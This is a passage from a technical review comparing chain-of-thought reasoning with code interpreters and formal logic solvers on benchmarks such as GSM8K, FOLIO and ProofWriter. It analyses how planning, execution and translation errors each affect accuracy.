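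Their other explanation is that a SayCan answer matches the reasoning step by step. For instance, the goal of having the coke in the trash corresponds to four actions in a row. A GSM8K answer is a single number that depends on every step before it. This explanation fits the bakery example well. A plan is a list, so the model can read the actions it has already written when it chooses the next one, and those actions serve as the missing intermediate values. Both explanations are plausible, and a dataset with long, difficult plans would help to tell them apart.

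### Later models

The Codex results are limited to one model, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat them exactly. Each team used one prompt format for the test, in which the answer immediately follows the program. Both teams used greedy decoding, so it is unknown whether self-consistency would have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

The closest replication on later models is *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which tested Mistral 7B, two versions of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In one condition, the model wrote a Python program and then stated the answer directly. In another, Python ran the program. The table shows the models' GSM8K scores next to those from the two Codex experiments.

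| Model | Program with Python | Program without Python | Chain of thought | Loss without Python | Gain over chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Faithful CoT | 72.3 | 21.5 | 63.3 | 50.8 | 9.0 |
| Codex, PAL | 72.0 | 23.2 | 65.6 | 48.8 | 6.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 10.6 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 19.6 | 86.4 | 60.7 | −6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.4 | 42.2 | 96.1 | 52.2 | −1.7 |
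| GPT-4o mini | 90.5 | 39.3 | 94.2 | 51.2 | −3.7 |

The four later models lose about as much accuracy as Codex did when they have to answer straight from their programs, without Python, except Llama 3.1 8B, which loses more (60.7 points). Yet for three of the four, Python no longer gives any advantage over chain of thought, and Llama 3.1 8B scores higher with chain of thought than with Python. A large loss in the ablation therefore doesn't show that the solver improves on the best available alternative.

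This is not an exact replication. Sprague and colleagues took their prompts from SatLM for the condition without Python and from PAL for the one with it, so the models may have written better programs in one condition than in the other. That could hardly account for a loss of 50 points, but it makes the smaller differences less reliable. Programs that failed to run also counted as wrong. They made up 8.6% of Mistral's programs, so Python's advantage for that model would have been larger if Mistral had written valid code more consistently. For the other three models the share was at most 1.5%, too little to explain why they did better with chain of thought. On a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, Python kept a clear lead for all four models.

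From these results and others, Sprague and colleagues argue that chain of thought helps mainly with execution. A model that has a complete program but must answer immediately does about as well as one with no program, and it improves greatly only when it works through the steps. The argument is persuasive for GSM8K, but planning and execution are harder to separate than it suggests. In a chain of thought, the model plans and calculates at the same time, so a value it has just worked out may help it choose the next step, whereas a program has to set out the whole solution before any values are known.

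The effect of removing a solver varies widely across their logic datasets. ContextHub consists of formal logic problems in everyday settings, and the solver was Z3, an automated theorem prover. On the easier deductive problems, GPT-4o mini scored 90.7% with Z3, 56.2% when it answered directly from its formal statements, and 59.2% with chain of thought. On FOLIO, a set of English statements to judge by first-order logic, removing Z3 did not lower accuracy for any of the four models and raised it by up to 3.9 points. One reason is that Z3 could not run between 17% and 47% of the models' translations, and the experimenters replaced each of these with a random guess.

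On GSM8K, the loss should also shrink as models get better at answering without written steps. Sprague and colleagues tested several larger models this way, with no solved examples in the prompt. GPT-4o scored 58.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.2%, close to Codex's score with chain of thought. On average, the answers began within the first 30 characters of the output, which left no room for written steps. In all six experiments in the table, the score without Python was within 7 points of the same model's score with direct answering. If that also holds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it could not lose much more than 40 points, even from a perfect score. Some of its direct answers may come from memory, because GSM8K has been public since 2021 and may have been in the training data.

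## Separating the effect of the program from the effect of running it

Replacing a chain of thought with a program and an interpreter puts the reasoning in code instead of English and has Python carry it out instead of the language model. If accuracy rises, either change could be responsible. Writing code may lead the model to set up the problem more carefully, as with Claire's eggs, or Python may avoid mistakes the model would have made.

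Separating the two effects requires a condition that changes only one of them. Python can't run reasoning written in English, so in this condition the model has to write a program and execute it itself, without the interpreter. The no-solver ablation of 2023 did this, but it also forced the model to answer immediately. A fairer test lets the model trace the program step by step, writing down the values as it goes. Comparing the results with ordinary chain of thought shows whether code is a better form for the reasoning, and comparing them with the results of running the same program shows what the interpreter adds.

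### Correct programs and lucky answers

The earlier estimate of accuracy as *t* × *e* left out right answers that follow a wrong program. With those included, the formula is:

accuracy = P(correct program) × P(correct execution, given a correct program) + P(wrong program) × *r*

Here a correct program is one that gives the right answer when Python runs it, and *r* is the chance that the model answers correctly despite a wrong program. With an interpreter, *r* is zero and accuracy is still the share of correct programs. When the model runs the program itself, it makes mistakes on some correct programs, but it can also answer correctly despite a wrong one by spotting the flaw, ignoring the program and answering from the question, or making a second error that cancels the first.

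The formula counts execution accuracy only on questions for which the model wrote a correct program, so it doesn't assume that translation and execution are independent. Those questions are probably easier than average. Testing the model on correct programs for every question, including programs it could not have written, would therefore probably underestimate the execution accuracy that the formula needs.

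### How errors compound

Execution usually takes several steps, and errors compound. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and any mistake ruins the answer, the chance of success over *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. Over eight steps, 95% accuracy per step gives a final accuracy of 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Raising per-step accuracy by 4 points, to 99%, raises final accuracy by about 26 points, to about 92%.

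Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find how long a task a model can complete. The model's chance of success falls to *s* after about ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps. It falls to 50% after about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

Real errors are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of its questions and 90% of steps right on the other half. It averages 95% per step, so the formula predicts about 66% accuracy over eight steps. Its actual accuracy is about 72%, because the errors are concentrated in the harder questions. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts.

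Other effects make long calculations harder. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

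Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The team edited the record of earlier turns to find out why. Most models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier total was correct, and they did worse still when the record contained errors. Using a larger model reduced the effect of the record's length but not the effect of its errors. The errors did not lower the accuracy of Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering.

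The first mistake in a sum already makes the total wrong, so this tendency to follow one mistake with another mainly makes recovery less likely. The decline in accuracy when the record is correct matters more here, because it lowers the chance of finishing without any mistake.

Written steps make a far larger difference. When models had to add all the numbers in one response without written steps, even very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps. However, addition is easier than running many programs, because a model can add numbers in any order, while each line of those programs needs the result of the one before.

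### Planning and execution in five settings

Sprague and colleagues included the missing condition in their 2024 experiments, which compared five settings. In two of them, the model answered directly or used ordinary chain of thought. In the other three, it wrote a translation, which they call a plan, and then answered immediately, traced the plan step by step, or passed it to a solver.

The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the four models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and GPT-4o mini), calculated from the published scores. GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers. The deductive problems in ContextHub involve working out what follows from some facts, while the abductive ones involve working out what would explain them.

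| Dataset | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Plan, immediate answer | Plan, traced by the model | Plan, run by a solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.1 | 83.2 | 27.9 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 8.1 | 38.2 | 10.4 | 38.1 | 60.1 |
| ContextHub, deductive | 44.1 | 61.5 | 52.8 | 60.8 | 83.9 |
| ContextHub, abductive | 44.0 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 69.7 |
| FOLIO | 62.3 | 63.3 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 58.9 |

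On three of the five datasets, accuracy when the model traced a formal plan was within a point of its accuracy with ordinary chain of thought. On GSM8K it was 5.6 points lower, mostly because of the two small models; Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini lost 1.4 and 2.2 points. Writing the reasoning in a formal language made little difference as long as the model still executed the plan itself.

Using a solver instead of tracing raised accuracy by 22 points on GSM8K-Hard, 23 on the deductive problems and 14 on the abductive ones. It added less than 4 points on GSM8K, where the models already made few execution mistakes. It lowered accuracy on FOLIO because the solver couldn't run many of the translations.

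Writing a plan and then answering immediately seems to help on ContextHub, but nearly all of the gain on each type of problem comes from a single model. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.0% to 55.8% on the deductive problems, and Mistral rose from 21.7% to 46.9% on the abductive ones. Those starting scores are so low that the plan may have helped in some other way, perhaps by getting the model to treat the question as a logic problem instead of guessing.

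Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. An equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response for about a tenth of the items. For 11 of 14 models, these items accounted for more than half of the improvement from chain of thought. An equals sign is a crude marker of calculation, but the result fits the idea that written steps mainly help with execution.

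In the five settings, the solvers did not run the same plans that the models traced, so some of the difference between tracing and running could come from translation rather than from the interpreter.

### The same program, traced and run

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, removed this weakness by using each program twice. In a single response, the model wrote a Python program, traced it in English and gave an answer. The team then ran the same program. In a separate condition, they told the model not to use code, and it reasoned only in English. The prompts were otherwise as similar as possible.

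The test covered 40 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, finding paths through networks and scheduling. Six models attempted each of the 1,113 problems three times, giving 20,034 comparisons. The models were Codestral, Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5.

Accuracy was 17.21% with English reasoning, 17.37% with tracing and 48.84% with Python. Tracing scored 0.15 points higher than English reasoning (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61), and Python scored 31.47 points higher than tracing (29.20 to 33.71). Results were similar across models. Every model scored between 42.1% and 52.7% with Python, and switching from English reasoning to tracing changed each model's accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.8 points.

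Both answers came from the same program, so the two methods can be compared directly. Only Python was right in 33.08% of comparisons, and only tracing was right in 1.61%.

| | Tracing right | Tracing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python right | 15.76 | 33.08 | 48.84 |
| Python wrong | 1.61 | 49.55 | 51.16 |
| Total | 17.37 | 82.63 | 100 |

Out of every 100 cases, 48.84 had a correct program, and the models answered 15.76 of those correctly, or about 32%. Of the 51.16 with a wrong program, they answered 1.61 correctly, or about 3%. These two rates are the unknowns in the accuracy formula, and substituting them reproduces the overall score for tracing: 0.488 × 0.323 + 0.512 × 0.031 ≈ 0.174.

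In principle, a model that traces its own program could notice a mistake that Python would execute without raising an error. The low value of *r* shows that the model rarely corrected such mistakes. To make up for its errors on correct programs, it would have had to reach the right answer on about 65% of the incorrect ones (33.08 out of 51.16). It did so on 3% at most, and Tong and colleagues point out that some of those successes may come from ignoring the program and answering the question directly.

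A model may also write a program and then reason as it would have done anyway, which complicates the comparison with English reasoning. Such a model would score about the same in both conditions, making English and code look equally good. The result shows that asking for a program brought no benefit without an interpreter, but it is weaker evidence that the models could use English and code equally well.

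### The theoretical argument

Tong and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that code should be at least as good as English for representing the reasoning. They describe a piece of reasoning by two lists of numbers. One is the core content that determines the answer, such as the rule for filling in a table. The other is surface variation that shouldn't affect the answer, such as variable names or choice of wording. A simple predictor estimates the answer as a weighted sum of all the numbers, with weights *v* on the surface part. Its average squared error is then:

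error = error from the core + *v*ᵀΣ*v*

Σ is the covariance matrix of the surface part, which measures how much the surface varies and in which directions. The argument assumes that English and code have the same core, and that English has all the surface variation of code plus extra variation unrelated to the answer. The final term is then at least as large for English as for code, whatever the weights, so no predictor of this kind can do worse with code than with English.

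The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. If English adds only noise, it can't help. But a real chain of thought adds more than noise. In the bakery problem, it includes the values 132 and 68, which aren't in the program. Those values follow from the program, so a reader who could execute it perfectly wouldn't need them, but writing out such values is much of the reason chain of thought works for a language model.

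The team also tested the idea on language models by translating programs back into English explanations, adding these to the questions and comparing them with the models' original English reasoning. Both improved accuracy, with no statistically significant difference between them. The detailed results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are less favourable to code. In the main test, the model scored 39.0% with the question alone, 52.0% with a translated program and 56.5% with its original reasoning. In a smaller test that varied the number of examples given to the translator, the translated versions scored between 5.7 and 13.3 points lower than the original reasoning. This may be because the original reasoning contained results the model had already worked out. The translation may also have lost some detail.

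### Which tasks produce the gap

The 31-point advantage is an average over very different tasks. Tong and colleagues group the tasks by how the work grows with problem size, and the table shows the three largest groups. For "NP-hard" problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

| Group | Problems | English reasoning | Tracing | Python |
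|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant time, such as arithmetic | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Quadratic time | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| NP-hard | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |

The six NP-hard tasks make up about a third of the problems but account for more than half of Python's advantage over tracing. The comparison is especially hard on the model in these tasks because the Python environment included PuLP and SciPy, which contain ready-made optimisation methods. A program can call a library to do the whole search in one line, and a model tracing that program must reproduce the search without seeing its steps.

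At the other extreme, every method scored zero on ten of the tasks, which account for 106 problems. Some of these tasks involve standard sorting and path-finding algorithms that models can normally write easily. Strict answer-format requirements may explain the zeros. These tasks reveal no difference between the methods and lower all three averages.

The six models were also far from the strongest available in 2026. In a smaller test of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% with English reasoning, 41.4% with tracing and 54.0% with Python, so the interpreter's advantage over tracing fell to about 13 points. That figure is probably too high, because the Python score counts only 324 of the 350 programs. If the missing programs count as wrong, the Python score drops to 50.0%.

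The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are harder to interpret because many responses are missing. Its reported scores are 52.7% for reasoning in English, 73.4% for tracing a program and 77.5% for Python, which would suggest that tracing is much better than reasoning in English. But of the 350 problems, the English score covers 330, the tracing score 158 and the Python score 138. If missing responses are counted as wrong, the order reverses, with scores of 49.7% for English, 33.1% for tracing and 30.6% for Python. The true figures could lie anywhere between the two sets, depending on why the responses are missing.

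### How well current models trace code

A more direct way to measure how well a model can execute a program itself is to give it a correct program and an input and ask for the output. The model doesn't have to translate a problem into code, and an interpreter would score 100%.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects using 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. It pairs each program with two inputs, one of which leads to a longer run. In one program, a loop runs 5 times for the short input and 1,002 times for the long one. Without tools, the models had to predict the output for each input, as well as the values of certain variables partway through the longer run and just after a loop had finished. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, excluding the few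 requests that returned no response.

| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
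| Qwen3.8 27B | High | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With extended reasoning, the best model executed short runs of these programs correctly 93% of the time, compared with about a third for the models and tasks that Tong and colleagues studied. The two figures come from different programs, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of progress. But without extended reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol got fewer than half of even the short runs right, so a model that can spend many tokens on tracing clearly depends on an interpreter much less than one that can't.

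Longer runs are still harder. When the four models with high reasoning were given the longer input to the same program, 339 answers changed from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right. Length may not be the only cause, because the longer inputs could also lead to larger numbers or different branches of the program.

A model could also get the correct output without tracing every step. The 1,002-character input in the example is "01" repeated 501 times, so a model could look for a formula instead of following the loop. This would fit the lower scores on questions about values inside the loop, since a shortcut to the final output may not provide those values. But those questions also required several values at once in a fixed format, which makes them harder for any method.

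Chen, Bucur and colleagues included one routine from a real software library. The routine finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network, and they used 30 inputs to produce 120 questions about it. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 correctly, and every other model and setting scored zero. This is only one routine, but it suggests that good results on contest programs may not carry over to other code.

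Models have less trouble predicting the output of very short programs. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that a model trained on records of running programs correctly predicted the output of 85.0% of the 800 Python functions in CRUXEval, which are 3 to 13 lines long. Text outputs were the main difficulty, making up 46% of the answers but 73% of the wrong predictions. In some other failures, the model reached its token limit before it finished tracing the program.

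Training on such recordings can greatly improve tracing. Chen, Bucur and colleagues cite an experiment at Meta in which it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. The model's score on a test of fixing real software faults barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. At least in that model, tracing code and writing correct code seem to be fairly separate skills. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) uses a related method to train a model to trace code where no interpreter is available. The method rewards the model for predicting the values at several points in a program as well as the final result.

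Questions about a function's inputs and outputs are much easier for an agent that can run code. In a pilot for *Codoku* (2026), GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, each within five minutes. Half of these tasks give an output and ask for an input that would produce it, and the agent can test candidate inputs by running the function.

### Setting up a problem without written steps

Tracing tests measure only execution, whereas Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured execution and translation separately in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* In one of their GSM8K problems, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. To test execution, they asked models to calculate 12 × (50/60). To test translation, they gave models the word problem and asked for the expression instead of the answer. In a symbolic version, Weng earns *x* dollars an hour and works for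 *y* minutes, and the right expression is *x* × (*y*/60).

The team tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Without written steps, the models were better at producing the expression than at calculating its value. Chain of thought improved their calculation far more than it improved their ability to produce the expression. The table shows the average gain for the four models whose results the team compared.

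| Task | Gain from chain of thought, in points |
|---|---|
| Full problem | 62.8 |
| Calculation from a given expression | 58.7 |
| Expression with numbers | 17.6 |
| Expression with symbols | 6.7 |

Calculation becomes the main obstacle when a model must do several operations without writing down the intermediate values, as expected if errors compound. On SVAMP, whose problems need only one operation, even small models calculated well, often better than they set up the problems.

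Llama 3 8B gave the right symbolic expression for only 45.7% of the GSM8K problems without written steps and 56.7% with them. Chain of thought raised its score on the full problems by 64.8 points, so it must have solved at least 64.8% of them, including some for which it couldn't write a correct expression. Chain of thought lets a model set up one part of a problem at a time, while a symbolic expression has to contain the whole solution. The symbolic test may therefore underestimate how well a model can plan when it can calculate along the way.

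Cheng and colleagues also looked for the two stages inside the models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each updating the model's internal state. In causal patching, researchers save the state at one layer while the model works on one problem, then copy it into the same layer while the model works on another. If the answer changes in the expected way, the copied state must have contained the relevant information.

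Suppose the first problem requires 5 + 3 and the second 11 − 7. Copying the state at layer 13 or 14 of Llama 3 8B from the first problem to the second made the model more likely to answer 18, which is 11 + 7, so only the addition had carried over. From layer 15, the first problem's numbers began to carry over too, and by layer 18 the model gave 8, the answer to the first problem. This suggests that the model first determines which operation it needs, then brings in the numbers and calculates.

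The operation also carried over from problems without numbers. Copying the state from a problem whose answer was *x* − *y* into one that required 5 + 3 could change the answer from 8 to 2. This worked even when the two problems had different wording, so the model seems to represent subtraction independently of the particular story or quantities. Two Qwen2.5 models showed the same order of stages in later layers.

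These experiments used short problems with whole numbers up to 50, and most needed only one operation. Llama 3 8B answered only 16.5% of two-operation problems correctly without written steps, so the team could study those problems only in the Qwen models. GSM8K problems take up to eight steps, and it is unknown whether a model that answers one without written steps also selects the operations before calculating.

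## Translation errors and the limits of formal solvers

When a solver computes the answer, a system's accuracy depends almost entirely on how well the model translates the problem into formal notation. Logic puzzles show clearly how translations fail, because a small word such as "only" can determine the answer and the notation must be precise.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose that only members use a pool, that everyone who uses the pool has a key, and that Ada is a member. Does Ada have a key? In first-order logic, a correct translation is:

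```
∀x (UsesPool(x) → Member(x))
∀x (UsesPool(x) → HasKey(x))
Member(ada)
Question: HasKey(ada)
```

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then". Terms such as `Member` are predicates. A theorem prover tries to derive the statement in question and then its opposite. Here it can derive neither, because no premise establishes that Ada uses the pool, so it correctly returns "uncertain".

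A *syntactic error* breaks the grammar of the formal language. If the model leaves out a closing bracket, the prover stops with an error message. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) found that the most common syntactic error was using the same symbol in two different ways. For example, a model might write `Summer(July4)`, where summer is a property of a date, and then `Loves(Alex, Summer)`, where it is something Alex loves.

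A *semantic error* produces a translation that runs but differs in meaning from the original. The model might translate "only members use the pool" as `∀x (Member(x) → UsesPool(x))`, which says that every member uses it. The prover then concludes that Ada uses the pool and therefore has a key, so it incorrectly returns "true" without warning.

Some questions have no good translation into a solver's language. Suppose the puzzle says that *most* members use the pool and asks whether Ada *probably* has a key. First-order logic has symbols for "all" and "some" but none for "most" or "probably". If the model writes "all" instead, the prover returns "true", which is more than the puzzle supports. A limit of the language can therefore look just like a semantic error.

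### How Logic-LM works

*Logic-LM* starts with a prompt that describes the grammar of a formal language and includes a few solved examples. The model lists the predicates it needs, then writes each formula next to the sentence it translates. The result only describes the problem, and the solver has to find the steps to the answer, whereas a PAL program sets out those steps itself.

The researchers chose a language and a solver for each dataset in advance. Puzzles with simple if-then rules go to Pyke, a logic programming engine, and problems in full first-order logic go to the theorem prover Prover9. Ordering puzzles go to a constraint solver, which searches for arrangements that satisfy every condition. Questions from the US law school admission test go to Z3.

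If the solver returns an error, the model receives its faulty formulas, the error message and examples of common mistakes with their corrections. It then tries again until the formulas run or it reaches the maximum number of attempts. If they still don't run, the model answers by chain of thought. When the solver returns a result, fixed rules or a language model match it to one of the answer options.

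The table shows GPT-4's 2023 results, in percent, without the repair step. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter are computer-generated puzzles. LogicalDeduction contains the ordering puzzles, and AR-LSAT contains the law school questions.

| Dataset | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Accuracy when they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 | 79.6 |
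| FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100.0 | 87.6 |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 60.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.4% over chain of thought is a relative improvement for GPT-3.5. With GPT-4, the average gain across the five datasets was 4.9 percentage points.

On PrOntoQA, every translation ran but about one in six led to a wrong answer, so the trouble there was meaning, not syntax. On AR-LSAT, two thirds of the translations didn't run at all. Logic-LM's overall score combines two sources:

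accuracy = share that ran × accuracy when run + share that failed × accuracy of the fallback

On AR-LSAT, the solver contributed about 20 points of accuracy (0.326 × 60.0). The other 23 points came from the chain-of-thought fallback, which therefore produced more than half of the system's correct answers.

Repair raised the share of FOLIO translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8% for GPT-4 and from 66.7% to 84.3% for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, that was about 12 more of the 204 questions, and the solver answered roughly nine of them correctly. The fallback already answered about 73% of such questions correctly, so repair made almost no difference to accuracy. GPT-3.5 had a weaker fallback and gained perhaps five correct answers. Over several rounds of repair, the share of translations that ran kept rising while accuracy levelled off. Error messages help a model write a valid formula but don't show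 whether the formula matches the English.

### What a solver cannot detect

*Logic-LM* reports a GPT-4 translation error in a puzzle that asks which of five golfers finished third. Dan finished second and above Eve, while Amy finished below Eve and above Eli. If first place is 1, "Dan finished above Eve" should become `Dan < Eve`, but GPT-4 wrote `Dan > Eve`. The correct constraints allow only the order Rob, Dan, Eve, Amy, Eli, so Eve finished third. The wrong constraint forces Eve into first place and allows three orders, two with Amy third and one with Rob third.

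The solver cannot detect this mistake because it receives only the formulas. `Dan > Eve` would be the right translation of a different puzzle, in which Dan finished below Eve, and the solver would receive the same input for both puzzles.

Some translation errors are detectable. A puzzle of this kind should have one solution, so finding three suggests an error but doesn't identify it. Contradictions are another sign, and *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tests for them by having models try to prove both a statement and its negation. On FOLIO, both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the method. Eight problems turned out to have faults in the dataset itself, mostly contradictory premises. Excluding these left at most four cases, so the test found more mistakes in the dataset than in the translations.

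*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* also reports 124 cases in which a valid proof led to a wrong answer. A language model judged that 95 of the translations matched the text. A valid proof from a correct translation can't reach a wrong conclusion, so some of the reference answers may be wrong, or the judge may have missed extra assumptions in the translations. If the judge missed them, comparing a translation with its English source is an unreliable way to find semantic errors.

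### Voting over several translations

SatLM and LINC appeared in the same year as Logic-LM, which used SatLM's constraint notation for the law school questions. SatLM's tests covered arithmetic as well as logic. LINC samples ten translations of each problem from the model and runs them all in Prover9. It discards any with syntactic errors and takes the most common answer.

Voting handled syntactic errors well. Olausson and colleagues found these errors in 13% of GPT-4's translations, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 38% of those by StarCoder+, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters. After the vote, only 2% of GPT-4's predictions on FOLIO ended in an error, because at least one of the ten translations nearly always ran.

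Majority voting can remove occasional mistakes, but it is less reliable against semantic errors, which many translations can share. If each translation independently has a 70% chance of giving the right answer, a majority of nine will be right about 90% of the time. If the chance is 40%, because most translations misread the same sentence, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, which is worse than using a single translation.

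The results depended heavily on how easy the sentences were to translate. On ProofWriter, whose sentences are short and computer-generated, GPT-4 scored 98.3% with LINC, 26 points more than with chain of thought. On FOLIO, which experts wrote in more natural English, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with chain of thought, a difference that was not statistically significant. LINC did help weaker models on FOLIO, raising GPT-3.5 from 54.9% to 62.6% and StarCoder+ from 41.8% to 56.0%. Chain of thought also had ten votes in these comparisons, so voting alone can't explain the gains.

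Many of LINC's errors came from information missing from the translation into logic. In one example, the premises were that people who read books gain knowledge and that Harry has read *Walden*. A human reader would conclude that Harry has gained knowledge, but the translation never stated that Harry is a person, so Prover9 returned "uncertain". In another, a model translated "Nazi German politician" as the single predicate `NaziGermanPolitician`. The prover couldn't conclude that the man was German, because provers don't interpret the words in a predicate's name.

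These omissions led LINC to answer "uncertain" more often than chain of thought did (57% of the time versus 41%, with GPT-4 on FOLIO). When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought, but it correctly identified only 60% of the true and false cases, compared with 75%. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might reasonably prefer LINC despite its slightly lower accuracy.

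The two methods also often failed on different problems. Both were wrong on 21 of the 182, and 16 of those were ambiguous or faulty. Choosing the correct answer whenever either method produced it would have scored 88%, but the system would need a way to identify which answer was correct.

### Faithful CoT on StrategyQA

Lyu and colleagues report that Faithful CoT scored 63.0% on the factual questions of StrategyQA, the only benchmark they tested where it scored lower than chain of thought, which reached 72.5%. In their error analysis, 29% of the errors were mistakes in Datalog syntax. On the DebugML project page, the team attributes the gap mainly to the small amount of Datalog in Codex's training data.

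Syntax errors probably explain most of the gap, but not all of it. If the 29% figure holds for all of the method's errors, syntax errors account for 10.7 percentage points of its error rate. If all those programs had run and given the right answer, accuracy would have been 73.7%, just above chain of thought. If they had run but been only as accurate as the other programs, it would have been about 70.6%.

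Factual questions cause other problems for a formal solver. *π-CoT* (2025) translates questions that require several facts into Prolog, a language closely related to Datalog. On three datasets, Prolog returned no solution for 20.0%, 27.0% and 39.6% of the questions. Some queries had missing quotation marks, and in other cases a necessary fact was missing. Prolog also matches text exactly, so it would treat "USA" and "United States" as different countries. Giving the facts back to the language model often solved this last problem, because the model can recognise that two names refer to the same thing.

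### Newer models

Logic-LM's repairs and LINC's votes make it hard to tell how much the solver itself contributes. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) removed both in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*. Each model had one attempt at a translation, and if the translation didn't run, the system guessed at random. With GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model, the solver's average effect across ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and LogicalDeduction ranged from a loss of 0.25 points to a gain of 0.63. Chain of thought already scored at least 96% on all three, so there was little room for improvement.

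The team then generated harder puzzles that required up to 17 steps of deduction. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last two columns leave out puzzles whose correct answer is "uncertain" and are based on the published accuracy for each answer.

| Steps | Chain of thought | Solver | Chain of thought, true or false only | Solver, true or false only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
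| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 67.2 | 74.7 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 51.0 | 62.8 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 | 36.5 | 57.5 |

According to the paper's summary, the solver method kept 76.7% of its accuracy on the longest puzzles, while chain of thought kept 62.2%. Each percentage is a ratio of two accuracy scores (73.7 to 96.0 for the solver).

The "uncertain" puzzles inflate both ratios. Even at 14 to 17 steps, both methods got more than 94% of them right, presumably in part because a method that fails to find a proof tends to answer "uncertain" anyway. On puzzles with a definite answer, the solver method kept 61% of its accuracy and chain of thought kept 39%. On the longest of these, the solver method leads by 21 points, compared with 14 when "uncertain" puzzles are included, but neither method is reliable.

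The solver's deductions stay just as reliable as puzzles get longer, but translation errors compound, as execution errors do. Each added sentence gives the model another chance to define a predicate inconsistently or attach a rule to the wrong person. A model that translates each sentence correctly 99% of the time will translate a whole set of 18 correctly only about 83% of the time.

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke regard the solver's advantage on these puzzles as an upper limit. They generated the puzzles from formal logic and turned them into English, which probably makes them easier to turn back into logic than ordinary text. They also discarded puzzles on which the solver and a language model gave different answers.

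Among open models, those with 1 to 4 billion parameters often failed to write valid formulas, while larger ones mostly wrote valid formulas but sometimes got the meaning wrong. Factors other than size also mattered. Small versions of DeepSeek-R1 almost never produced a usable translation because they kept trying to solve the puzzle in prose. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 98.8% on ProofWriter with chain of thought but 45.0% with the solver.

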